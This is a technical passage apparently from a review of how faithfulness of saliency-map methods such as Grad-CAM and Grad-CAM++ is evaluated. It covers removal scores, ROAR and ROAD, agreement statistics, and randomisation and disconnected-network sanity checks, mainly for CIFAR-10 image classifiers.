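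Caicedo and colleagues also did not include a random ordering of patches, so readers can't tell how much of a score of 0.6 even a random map would receive. They print a sparseness formula based on $L_1$ and $L_2$ but computed the values with Quantus, so the sparseness figures in the table are probably Gini indices. By the printed formula, Eigen-CAM's 0.617 on ResNet-18 would mean that its maps were typically about as concentrated as a single hot cell, which is unlikely. The order of the methods is probably the same under either measure. Comparing region-deletion scores across architectures, such as Grad-CAM's 0.629 and 0.551, raises separate problems.

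### Pictures unlike the training data

All the scores so far share a weakness because they rely on images unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a black square over the hull or with everything but the hull blacked out. If the network's confidence falls, it may have lost information it needed, or it may just respond unpredictably to unfamiliar images.

The second effect can be large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the same design from scratch on the altered pictures, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there, but the original network could not use it.

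Removal scores still have some value for comparing methods on one network, since all the methods produce damaged pictures. However, the damage depends on the shape of the map, and it affects some networks more than others. Researchers have tried three ways to avoid this problem.

**Blurring.** Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image because a plain background creates sharp edges that can act as false evidence. For example, an oval region on a grey background may look like a balloon. But blurring hides less, and they found it unsuitable for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the colours that remain. On CIFAR-10 this matters even more for backgrounds, because blurring preserves colours such as the blue of water.

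**Retraining.** Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The researcher makes a heat map for every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training set, and measures its accuracy on the damaged test set. If $t$ is the share removed and $f_t$ the network retrained at that level, the score is

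$$\text{ROAR}(t) = \text{accuracy of } f_t \text{ on test images without their top } t \text{ pixels}$$

and a low accuracy is good, because it means that the map found the informative pixels. In an artificial test with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative, they ranked the useless inputs first on purpose. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until the informative inputs began to disappear.

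The obvious drawback is computing time. With five levels and five repetitions, each method needs 25 trained networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used three repetitions for eight methods, or 120 networks in total, so it ran the test on CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in its results. On CIFAR-10, training 25 networks now takes about two hours at five minutes per ResNet-18, or 82 seconds with Jordan's 3.29-second network, not counting the heat maps.

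The more serious problem is that the score no longer describes the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR evaluates a series of retrained networks and thus mostly indicates which features matter in the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of network, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original one too. If accuracy holds, however, the removed pixels may still have mattered to the original network. For the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, a faithful map highlights the tag. Once the tags are removed, the retrained network can learn to recognise the horses themselves, so accuracy barely falls and ROAR gives the faithful map a bad score. This comes close to disqualifying ROAR for anyone who wants to know what a particular network uses.

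Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the removed pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how strong this cue is on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 only on the masks, which record which pixels a heat map would remove and contain no colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks of one method, compared with 85% for full images. A map that traces the outline of a ship can therefore get a bad ROAR score because the retrained network can recognise the ship from the outline of the removed pixels.

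**Imputation** replaces the hidden pixels with plausible values. Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. When some neighbours are also missing, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

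They call the resulting test ROAD, short for remove and debias. It measures the original network's accuracy on the filled-in images, without retraining:

$$\text{ROAD}(t) = \text{accuracy of the original } f \text{ on test images with their top } t \text{ pixels filled in}$$

A good attribution method gives low accuracy when the most relevant pixels are removed first and high accuracy when the least relevant are removed first. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. Skipping the retraining made little difference once the holes were filled in this way. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the rankings of eight methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 when a fixed colour was used. Filling in the holes also made the two removal orders agree much better, although removal scores on CIFAR-10 still disagree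 enough to be a problem.

ROAD's weakness is that it assumes missing pixels can be estimated from their neighbours. This works for scattered pixels, and the eight methods that Rong and colleagues tested all produce pixel-level maps. But using a Grad-CAM++ map to choose which pixels to hide on CIFAR-10 removes whole 8×8 blocks. Averaging inwards from the edge of a block leaves a smooth smudge that is probably easy to recognise as artificial. A generative network could fill the block more realistically, but it must be trained separately, and what it generates may add evidence for or against the class.

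### An advantage for blurry maps

Neither ROAR nor ROAD treats coarse and fine maps equally. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better in ROAR on CIFAR-10 than the paper's own method, which produces more detailed maps. The paper suggested that the smoothness of Grad-CAM's maps may have helped. After smoothing, the detailed maps did about as well as Grad-CAM's.

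Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this systematically on CIFAR-10 and on sets of house-number pictures and bird photographs. They blurred heat maps from various methods without using the network or the images. Blurring cannot add information about the network to a map, so a valid test of faithfulness should not consistently give blurred maps better scores. Yet the blurred maps got better ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons and better ROAD scores in 78 of 81.

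Removing one solid region of an image lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels of the same total area, even when no heat map guides the removal. On the bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels and retraining left an accuracy of 71%, but removing one random rectangle of the same area left only 28%.

Grad-CAM's maps are already smooth, and Song and colleagues found no clear effect of blurring on them. The bias should therefore matter less when comparing Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on the same grid than when comparing either with pixel-level methods. It still affects the choice of baseline, because a Grad-CAM++ map may beat randomly scattered pixels just by removing solid blocks. The fair control on CIFAR-10 is to remove the same number of map cells in random order.

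## Whether the scores agree with one another

Researchers present most removal scores as measures of faithfulness. If the scores do measure faithfulness, two of them should usually favour the same heat map, and one score should favour the same method on most images. Tomsett and colleagues tested both expectations on CIFAR-10, which can be done without knowing which map is correct.

### Four methods and an edge detector

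Their network had six convolutional layers and reached 86% test accuracy. For each of the 10,000 test images, they made maps with four methods that give every pixel its own value. Sensitivity analysis uses the size of the class score's gradient at each pixel, and gradient × input multiplies that gradient by the pixel's input value. Deep Taylor decomposition passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. SHAP estimates how much each pixel contributes to the class score compared with a set of reference images. They also made a map with a Sobel edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network.

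They scored all the maps with AOPC, hiding up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. They also computed a version of faithfulness correlation that alters one pixel at a time, at 100 random positions. To hide a pixel, they replaced it with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Each image gives a ranking of the methods, from the one whose map scored best to the one whose map scored worst. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from content analysis and psychology, measures how well these rankings agree:

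$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For rankings without ties, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between a method's ranks on two images, and $D_e$ is the average expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 if the rankings are random.

With five methods and many images, $D_e$ is 4. Suppose one image ranks the methods A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them C, B, A, E, D. The squared differences are 4, 0, 4, 1 and 1, which average 2. If the average over all pairs of images were also 2, alpha would be 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

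Alpha is closely related to Spearman's rank correlation, which is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of values. Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With many images and no ties, alpha equals the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of images.

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value that Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48.

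| Score | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without it | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The AOPC figures are for 100 hidden pixels. With fewer pixels hidden, alpha was lower still.

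Alpha also depends on which methods are in the comparison. The edge detector usually ranked last when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and including it raised alpha from 0.37 to 0.48. A study that compares good methods with an obviously bad one will therefore make its score look more reliable than a study that compares methods of similar quality.

### Precise averages, unpredictable images

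Published comparisons seldom show this disagreement because they report averages. Tomsett and colleagues had very narrow confidence intervals for their mean AOPC scores, although the scores varied widely between images. Averaging over more images narrows the confidence interval without reducing the variation between images.

For example, suppose method A beats method B by 0.05 on average, and the difference varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 0.044 to 0.056, so A is clearly better on average. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, A beats B on only 57% of images, so the average is little better than a coin toss for deciding which method's map to trust for a single image.

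On the other hand, a low alpha does not make the average ranking unstable. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing predicts how strongly the average ranks from two separate samples of $N$ images should correlate:

$$\frac{N\alpha}{1+(N-1)\alpha}$$

If alpha is 0.13, the predicted reliability of the average score is 0.60 for samples of ten images and 0.94 for samples of 100. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the scores will not rank maps consistently on new test images. This is true for single images, but averages over a few hundred images should be fairly consistent if the researcher uses the same score throughout.

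### When the order of removal reverses the ranking

Changing the score can reverse the ranking. When Tomsett and colleagues hid the most relevant pixels first, gradient × input did best if they covered the pixels with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they used random colours. When they hid the least relevant pixels first, whichever colours they used, deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which ignores the network, did best and gradient × input came last.

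They give two reasons. First, the edge detector assigns low importance to large areas of uniform colour, such as a clear sky, and painting part of the sky in the average colour removes little that the network needs, so any map that resembles an edge drawing scores well. Second, gradient × input and SHAP can give negative values to pixels that count as evidence against the class, and the test hides those pixels first. Hiding them should raise the network's confidence, but confidence was already above 99% for 59% of the images and could hardly rise further. On the 1,600 images with at most 80% confidence, both methods did better than a random order, as expected.

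The correlations between scores point to another problem. For SHAP's maps, the two AOPC scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 across images. That sounds like agreement, but a high AOPC is bad when the least relevant pixels go first. The images on which SHAP did well on one test therefore tended to be those on which it did badly on the other. A likely explanation is that some images lose confidence easily whichever pixels one hides, which raises both scores. If so, part of what AOPC measures is how fragile the network's answer is, which has nothing to do with the map. (By the same logic, the slight negative correlations between single-pixel correlation and least-relevant-first AOPC, which Tomsett and colleagues list as a further inconsistency, are weak agreement.)

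The scores also differed between classes. Maps of frogs generally scored better than maps of other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and worse when the least relevant were removed first. A comparison of two methods or networks should therefore use the same images for both.

Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an example of what can go wrong, not as a general law. They tested one network, hid individual pixels, and left out Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Their design would suit those two methods poorly. On a 4×4 grid, 100 pixels cover about one and a half cells, so the test would check little more than the map's highest or lowest point.

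### How often Grad-CAM++ beats Grad-CAM

For two methods, one can calculate alpha from the win rate. Suppose Grad-CAM++ beats Grad-CAM on a share $p$ of the images, with no ties. Two randomly chosen images then give the same order with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ and opposite orders otherwise, so

$$\alpha = (2p-1)^2$$

The win rates that Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported for average drop on ImageNet correspond to alphas of 0.53 with AlexNet, 0.17 with VGG-16 and 0.04 with ResNet-50. An alpha of 0.65 would require a win rate of about 90%. On ResNet-50, which has the same kind of final layers as the usual CIFAR-10 networks, average drop can rarely be relied on to show which of the two maps is better for a particular image.

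*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) measured alpha for twelve methods, including Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. It used ResNet-50 networks with 7×7 maps and 100 to 200 images from each of five datasets, none of them CIFAR-10. On photographs of cars, average drop had an alpha of 0.61, compared with 0.07 for a reversed version that hides what the map highlights and measures the fall in confidence.

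Their main aim was to change these figures by training the networks differently. They added training pictures damaged in the same ways as those used to compute the scores, and used a training rule that discourages overconfidence. On the cars, alpha for the reversed version rose from 0.07 to 0.36, while alpha for average drop fell from 0.61 to 0.50. Accuracy on undamaged pictures barely changed, from 87.1% to 86.2%. The same score can therefore be much more reliable on one network than on another that classifies equally well, which is a problem for anyone using it to compare the two.

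### Do the averages agree?

Low agreement between images would matter less if different scores gave the same average ranking of methods. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, tested whether they do, using 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a ResNet-50 and 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They averaged each of 14 scores over the images for nine methods, including Grad-CAM but not Grad-CAM++. They also scored three dummy maps that explain nothing, namely random noise, a Sobel edge map and a blob in the centre of the image.

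Stassin and colleagues compared scores using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of methods that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On CIFAR-10, deletion pixel by pixel and deletion in small patches had a tau of 0.79, which means that they agreed on about 59 of the 66 pairs formed by the twelve methods. The paper reports no other significant agreement among the faithfulness scores on CIFAR-10, and no pair of faithfulness scores agreed significantly on all the networks and datasets.

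The replacement colour also affected the rankings. In the ImageNet experiments, the pixel-by-pixel deletion ranking made with white or random values sometimes had a tau below 0.2 with the one made with black. Deletion in patches was much more stable, with a tau above 0.85 for every pair of colours. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) likewise argues that insertion and deletion rankings depend heavily on what replaces the hidden pixels, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that they also depend on patch size and on whether the predicted or the correct class is used.

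The dummy maps did surprisingly well. No faithfulness score consistently ranked all three near the bottom, and with ResNet-50, random noise ranked well on both kinds of deletion. This is probably because hiding pixels in a random order scatters black dots over the picture, which disrupts the predictions of a network that wasn't trained on such pictures. Song and colleagues found the opposite bias in ROAR and ROAD, which favored blurred maps. The choice of removal score alone can therefore determine whether scattered or smooth maps rank higher.

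Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, which tested 14 methods, again including Grad-CAM, on eight datasets. For CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet-20 and 256 correctly classified images. They found that different scores seem to measure different properties of a map, and that results on one dataset may not carry over to another.

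### From second place to fourteenth

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, a larger benchmark by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, ranks 17 methods, including Grad-CAM++, with 20 scores. Its image experiments cover ImageNet, retina scans and satellite pictures, with two convolutional networks and a transformer. The table gives the ranks for five of the eleven faithfulness scores, where 1 is best.

| Score | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
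|---|---|---|
| IROF (hides whole segments of the picture) | 3 | 2 |
| ROAD | 4 | 5 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 9 | 10 |
| Insertion | 11 | 13 |
| Deletion | 12 | 14 |

Grad-CAM++ ranks as one of the most faithful methods or one of the least, depending on the score. The disagreement looks systematic. Judging by the result for random noise, deletion gives better scores to maps that scatter the hidden pixels. IROF removes that advantage by hiding whole segments, and ROAD reduces it by filling in missing pixels from their neighbours. Both are probably fairer to coarse maps.

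Grad-CAM ranks higher than Grad-CAM++ on nine of the eleven scores, though the two methods are close on most of them. This is further evidence that Grad-CAM++ is not more faithful in general, despite its large lead in average drop.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether a method's ranks varied less between the faithfulness scores than random ranks would. Grad-CAM++'s ranks varied significantly less in 56% of the combinations of network and dataset, compared with an average of 44% across all methods.

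*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, shows an even sharper reversal. It compared eleven methods, including Grad-CAM but not Grad-CAM++, on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, using a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-Base and CLIP. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the eleven (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165).

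This resembles the reversal on CIFAR-10, for a mathematical reason. If the program replaces pixels the same way in both cases and goes through the whole image, inserting the most relevant pixels first produces the same pictures as removing the least relevant first, in reverse order. Insertion and deletion therefore test different ends of the ranking. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that coarse maps restore confidence quickly but also include many irrelevant pixels.

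They combine their six scores by averaging each method's ranks, which hides such conflicts. In the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, the values for Grad-CAM in this experiment correspond to ranks of 1, 11, 1, 1, 3 and 10. The mean is 4.5, which suggests a decent all-round method, although Grad-CAM was close to that position on only one score. (The main paper prints a mean of 2.67. Two of the six scores also have identical values for every method on ImageNet, although they are supposed to measure different things, so the averages need checking.)

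The overall ranking of the methods also changed with the network. SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the picture, ranked first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM ranked first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several diverse scores and reporting where they disagree, which is better than averaging them.

### Maps built to maximise the score

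The methods discussed so far were not designed to score well on these tests. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a method to do so. The classifier stays fixed, and a second network uses its internal activations to give each pixel an importance score. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with blur, black or noise, and adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. The average of that confidence over all possible numbers of kept pixels is the area under the insertion curve.

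On 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers, the resulting maps averaged 0.494 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.390 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.422 for RISE. They ranked first on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG-16.

A high score is weak evidence of anything else once someone has optimised for it. Møller and colleagues defend their approach against this objection on several grounds. If a good ranking is one whose top pixels preserve the prediction however many are kept, then maximising the area is the direct way to find it. Training with random numbers of pixels and three kinds of replacement makes it harder to exploit any one setting. The maps also did well on other tests. They changed least when the researchers added slight noise to the picture, and they depended on the classifier's weights. On ResNet-50, hiding 16.8% of the picture in the order the maps ranked the pixels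 was enough to change the prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE.

The defence is reasonable but incomplete. Hiding pixels until the prediction changes is another removal test, and it uses black pixels like those used in training, so it is not an independent check. Stability under noise is a different property from faithfulness. The results do establish that the method finds small sets of pixels that are sufficient for the prediction, which can be useful in itself.

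However, sufficient pixels need not be the ones the classifier used. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) makes this distinction, and it also optimises the insertion curve before examining the computation inside the network. A high area under the curve shows that the kept pixels can produce the confidence along that series of pictures, but the network may process those pictures differently from the original.

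Insertion and deletion scores can also disagree when an image contains redundant evidence. Suppose a network can recognise a ship from either the hull or the water alone. A map that ranks the hull first will do well on insertion, because the hull restores full confidence. It will do badly on deletion at first, because the water keeps confidence high after the hull is removed. Both scores work as intended, since insertion tests whether the hull is sufficient for recognition and deletion tests whether it is necessary.

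A single ranking of pixels may also be unable to give the best set at every size. The most informative single patch might be the middle of the ship, while the most informative pair might be the bow and the stern. Møller and colleagues admit that real networks probably behave this way. They reply that every method that presents one heat map assumes a single ranking works at every size. That is true, but it means that heat maps in general share this weakness.

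### Agreement on the wrong thing

Even high reliability would not show that a score measures the quality of a map. Average drop had an alpha of 0.61 on the car photographs, far above that of its reversed version, yet a map of all ones gets a perfect average drop. Rewarding broad maps may have raised its alpha, because some methods produce broader maps than others on nearly every picture, and a score that rewards broad maps will rank those methods consistently.

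Concentration scores agree even better. In Stassin and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the Gini index and entropy had a tau of 0.94, which means they agreed on about 64 of the 66 pairs. Klein and colleagues found almost no disagreement among their three concentration scores, and were suspicious of the result. Grad-CAM and similar methods scored as more complex than many pixel-level methods, whose maps look noisier to a person. Klein and colleagues point out that all three formulas treat each pixel separately, so a smooth region counts as many important pixels instead of one important area. The formulas agree because they share this feature, so their agreement is not evidence that a person would find the maps easier to understand.

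When alpha is low, by contrast, a score's ranking of two methods can change almost at random from one ship to the next. A researcher then cannot use the score to say that the Grad-CAM++ map of a particular ship is more faithful than the Grad-CAM map, but can still compare the methods' average scores if the score is valid.

Checking a score before using it takes little work on CIFAR-10. The researcher can compute alpha or the win rate on a few hundred images, repeat the test with another replacement colour, and add an edge detector and a random map to the comparison. If the edge detector wins, the score is not measuring faithfulness, even if the edge detector wins on every image and alpha is 1.

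## Whether the maps show what a network uses

Besides scoring heat maps, researchers have tested them on networks they had tampered with, so that they knew part of the right answer in advance. These tests matter because of how people read a map. Someone who sees a bright patch over a ship usually reasons like this:

1. The map is bright over the hull.
2. So the network's output depends on that part of the picture.
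3. So the network recognises ships by their hulls.

Statement 2 follows from statement 1 only if the map reflects the trained network, not just the picture, and assigns importance to the right regions. Statement 3 follows from statement 2 only if the network responds to the same thing in that region that a person sees there.

### Maps from a scrambled network

If a map explains a trained network, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight-randomisation test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the label-randomisation test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such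 a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain pixel gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. In the weight test, the maps from these two methods hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was random.

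Grad-CAM's pass was less clear than that summary suggests. On structural similarity, one of several measures Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps, Grad-CAM's maps for an ImageNet network stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two failing methods did. The measure may partly explain this, because smooth maps with large dark areas tend to score as similar. Passing is also only a minimum requirement, since a method can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

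Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM++, but there is a reason to expect it to do worse than Grad-CAM. Suppose a CIFAR-10 ResNet keeps its trained convolutional layers, but its final linear layer gets random weights with a mean of zero. In Grad-CAM, positive and negative channels largely cancel out, so the pattern of bright cells changes with each new set of random weights. Grad-CAM++ drops the negative channels, leaving a sum of activations with random positive weights, which resembles the total activation in each cell.

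Grad-CAM++ maps made with different random final weights can be very similar. Suppose the weights are normally distributed and a cell's activation is spread evenly over 512 channels. Ignoring the slight reduction from the Grad-CAM++ coefficients, the random part of the cell's weighted sum of activations is only about 6% of the sum's expected value. Nearly every set of random weights would then give much the same map, and so would every class. The map would probably still highlight the main object, such as a ship, because the strongest activations on CIFAR-10 often coincide with it.

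This argument is an inference, and it covers only the final layer, because randomising earlier layers also changes the activations. But Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, tested Grad-CAM++ directly on VGG-16. They computed the correlation between the maps for the classes the network scored highest and lowest. The correlation should be low if a method explains a particular class.

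They also played the pointing game on photographs that contained objects of several classes. The ordinary version tests each object with the map for its own class, while their restricted version uses the map for the network's top class for every object. If a method ignores the class, both versions give the same result.

| Method | Correlation between the two classes' maps | Pointing game (%) | Restricted pointing game (%) |
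|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2 | 54.1 |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values | 0.69 | 60.4 | 58.1 |
| Grad-CAM++, one block of layers earlier | 0.23 | 36.3 | 37.1 |

Computing the map for a different class improved Grad-CAM's result by 25 percentage points and Grad-CAM++'s by only 12. The version with absolute values, which counts evidence against a class as evidence for it, gained almost nothing. Grad-CAM++ is close to Grad-CAM with only positive gradients, so its smaller gain is probably due to discarding the negative ones.

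Khakzar and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind no longer explain the prediction. That is too strong for Grad-CAM++ at the last layer, because the correlation of 0.37 is far from 1 and there is still a gain of 12 points. The conclusion fits better one block earlier, where the correlation is low but the choice of class no longer helps the map find the right object. This problem is worth checking for when using an earlier layer on CIFAR-10 to get a finer map grid.

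They also ran the weight-randomisation test, and present the results as graphs without numerical values. Grad-CAM++ was less sensitive to random weights in earlier layers. This supports the inference about positive channels, but the result may not carry over to a CIFAR-10 ResNet, which has only one dense layer after its last feature maps, whereas VGG-16 has several. A researcher could test a ResNet directly in minutes by replacing the final layer's weights with random ones, recomputing the maps for a few hundred images, and correlating them with the originals.

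### What a failed randomisation test means

A good method can produce a map that changes little when the network's weights are scrambled. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may reasonably highlight it too, because its filters have nothing else to respond to. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs that show one centred object, and with CIFAR-10 pictures, which are similar.

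They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the obvious one. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they put a shape next to a digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. They also paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to classify only the picture from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation passed these tests because its maps changed when the network changed and, in the tasks with two objects, highlighted the one that determined the answer.

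Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that the outcome depends on the combination of method, network and task, so a failure on one task does not show that a method ignores the weights in general. That seems right, but it is a limited defence of these methods. Yona and Greenfeld judged their maps from examples, and showed that guided backpropagation can respond to the weights on tasks designed to reveal this. On an ordinary task, a user still gets a map that would have looked much the same if the network had not been trained.

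The objection is also a weak defence of Grad-CAM++, because the pointing game used photographs with several objects, where the correct maps for two classes differ. Mosaics of several pictures would suit a randomisation test on CIFAR-10 better than single images.

### Bright regions that cannot affect the output

A map can depend on the network and still highlight a region the network doesn't use. Proving this requires a network known not to use a particular region. Two groups have built such networks by cutting connections.

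Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, begin with a theorem about Grad-CAM. Their network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer. They set all the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the picture to zero, so that this half cannot affect the class score (apart from a narrow strip at the border), and draw the other weights at random with standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map in any cell is at least

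$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert$$

where $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps before pooling, $h' \times w'$ their size after it, and $\lVert m\rVert$ the square root of the sum of squares of the pixel values under the cell's filter. The bound is positive wherever the picture is not black, and it is the same in the disconnected half as in the connected half.

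Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradients over the whole grid and multiplies the entire feature map by that average. Every gradient in the lower half is zero, but gradients in the upper half make the average nonzero, so Grad-CAM still gives weight to the activations in the lower half.

The theorem covers only an untrained network, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet after disconnecting the lower nine of the fourteen rows in its last feature maps. This kept the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, from influencing the output. The network still reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the intact version. The researchers then gave it pictures with two objects of the same class, one in those bottom rows and one above them, and measured how much of each saliency map lay in the bottom rows.

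The measure is the square root of the sum of the map's squared values over the invisible part, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score √0.24, or 49%, and a correct map would score 0%.

| Method | Score in the invisible part (%) |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 |
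| Opti-CAM | 32.7 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 |

These figures are for pictures made by stacking two photographs, and generated pictures gave almost the same results. Grad-CAM++ was worse than Grad-CAM on both sets. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map, as might be expected, since it uses nothing after the last feature maps. HiResCAM avoids the problem because it works cell by cell, so a zero gradient gives a zero in the map.

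Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same fault using a different setup. They arranged four pictures in a 2×2 grid, with pictures of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. They passed each picture through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own final layer, so the class score for the top-left picture could not depend on the other three.

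The maps from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM highlighted both pictures of that class, though only one could have affected the score. Layer-CAM, which does not average the gradients, highlighted only that one. These results come from VGG19 and ResNet152 on ImageNet, and Rao and colleagues report similar ones for other networks and for CIFAR-10. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), they acknowledge that the test can identify impossible maps but cannot show whether a map is correct within the picture that could have affected the score.

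Neither experiment shows that Grad-CAM goes wrong at the last layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet. Averaging the gradients distorts the map only if they differ between cells, and with global average pooling they are the same in every cell of a channel. If such a network processes a mosaic with two ships, both ships raise the ship score, so a map that highlights both is right. Averaging can cause errors in networks with dense layers after the last feature maps, such as VGG-16, and at earlier layers of a ResNet. A comparison between a VGG and a ResNet may therefore include an error that affects only the VGG.

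Mosaics on an intact network have the opposite weakness, because a map can be right to mark areas outside the correct picture as important. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in which the second dog did influence the score for the first. A cat and a dog in the same CIFAR-10 mosaic would probably cause a similar problem.

### A bright cell and the pixels beneath it

Another problem with location does affect ResNets. Grad-CAM++ assigns each cell's importance to the pixels beneath it, but the information in that cell can come from elsewhere in the image.

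In the disconnected VGG-16, only five of the fourteen rows of cells, or 36% of the grid, were still connected to the output, but they could draw on 76% of the picture. HiResCAM, which scored perfectly, never highlighted the region that the network could not use, but it also left out much of the region that the network could use. Its map is zero in all nine disconnected rows of cells, which cover 144 rows of pixels after enlargement, although the network could use 90 of those 144 through the filters of the rows above.

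On CIFAR-10, the filters reach even further relative to the picture, since a cell in the last layer of ResNet-18 can respond to every pixel. For example, if a 3×3 filter's only non-zero weight were the one for the left-hand neighbour, the filter would copy the whole feature map one cell to the right. Two such filters in a row would shift the evidence from a tag in the lower left corner by two cells, which is 16 pixels on a 4×4 grid. Grad-CAM++ would then highlight the lower middle of the picture, where there may be only grass. Training is unlikely to produce pure copying, but real filters routinely mix neighbouring cells.

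According to Rao and colleagues, Grad-CAM as normally used explains only the final part of the network and treats all the convolutional layers as preprocessing. They found that several pixel-level methods locate objects about as well as Grad-CAM when they are also applied to the last layer. Part of Grad-CAM's good reputation therefore comes from the easier task of explaining only the final part of the network. To check whether the pixels under a bright cell matter, a researcher has to change them and measure the output, which has all the difficulties of removal scores.

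### Confident answers from fifty pixels

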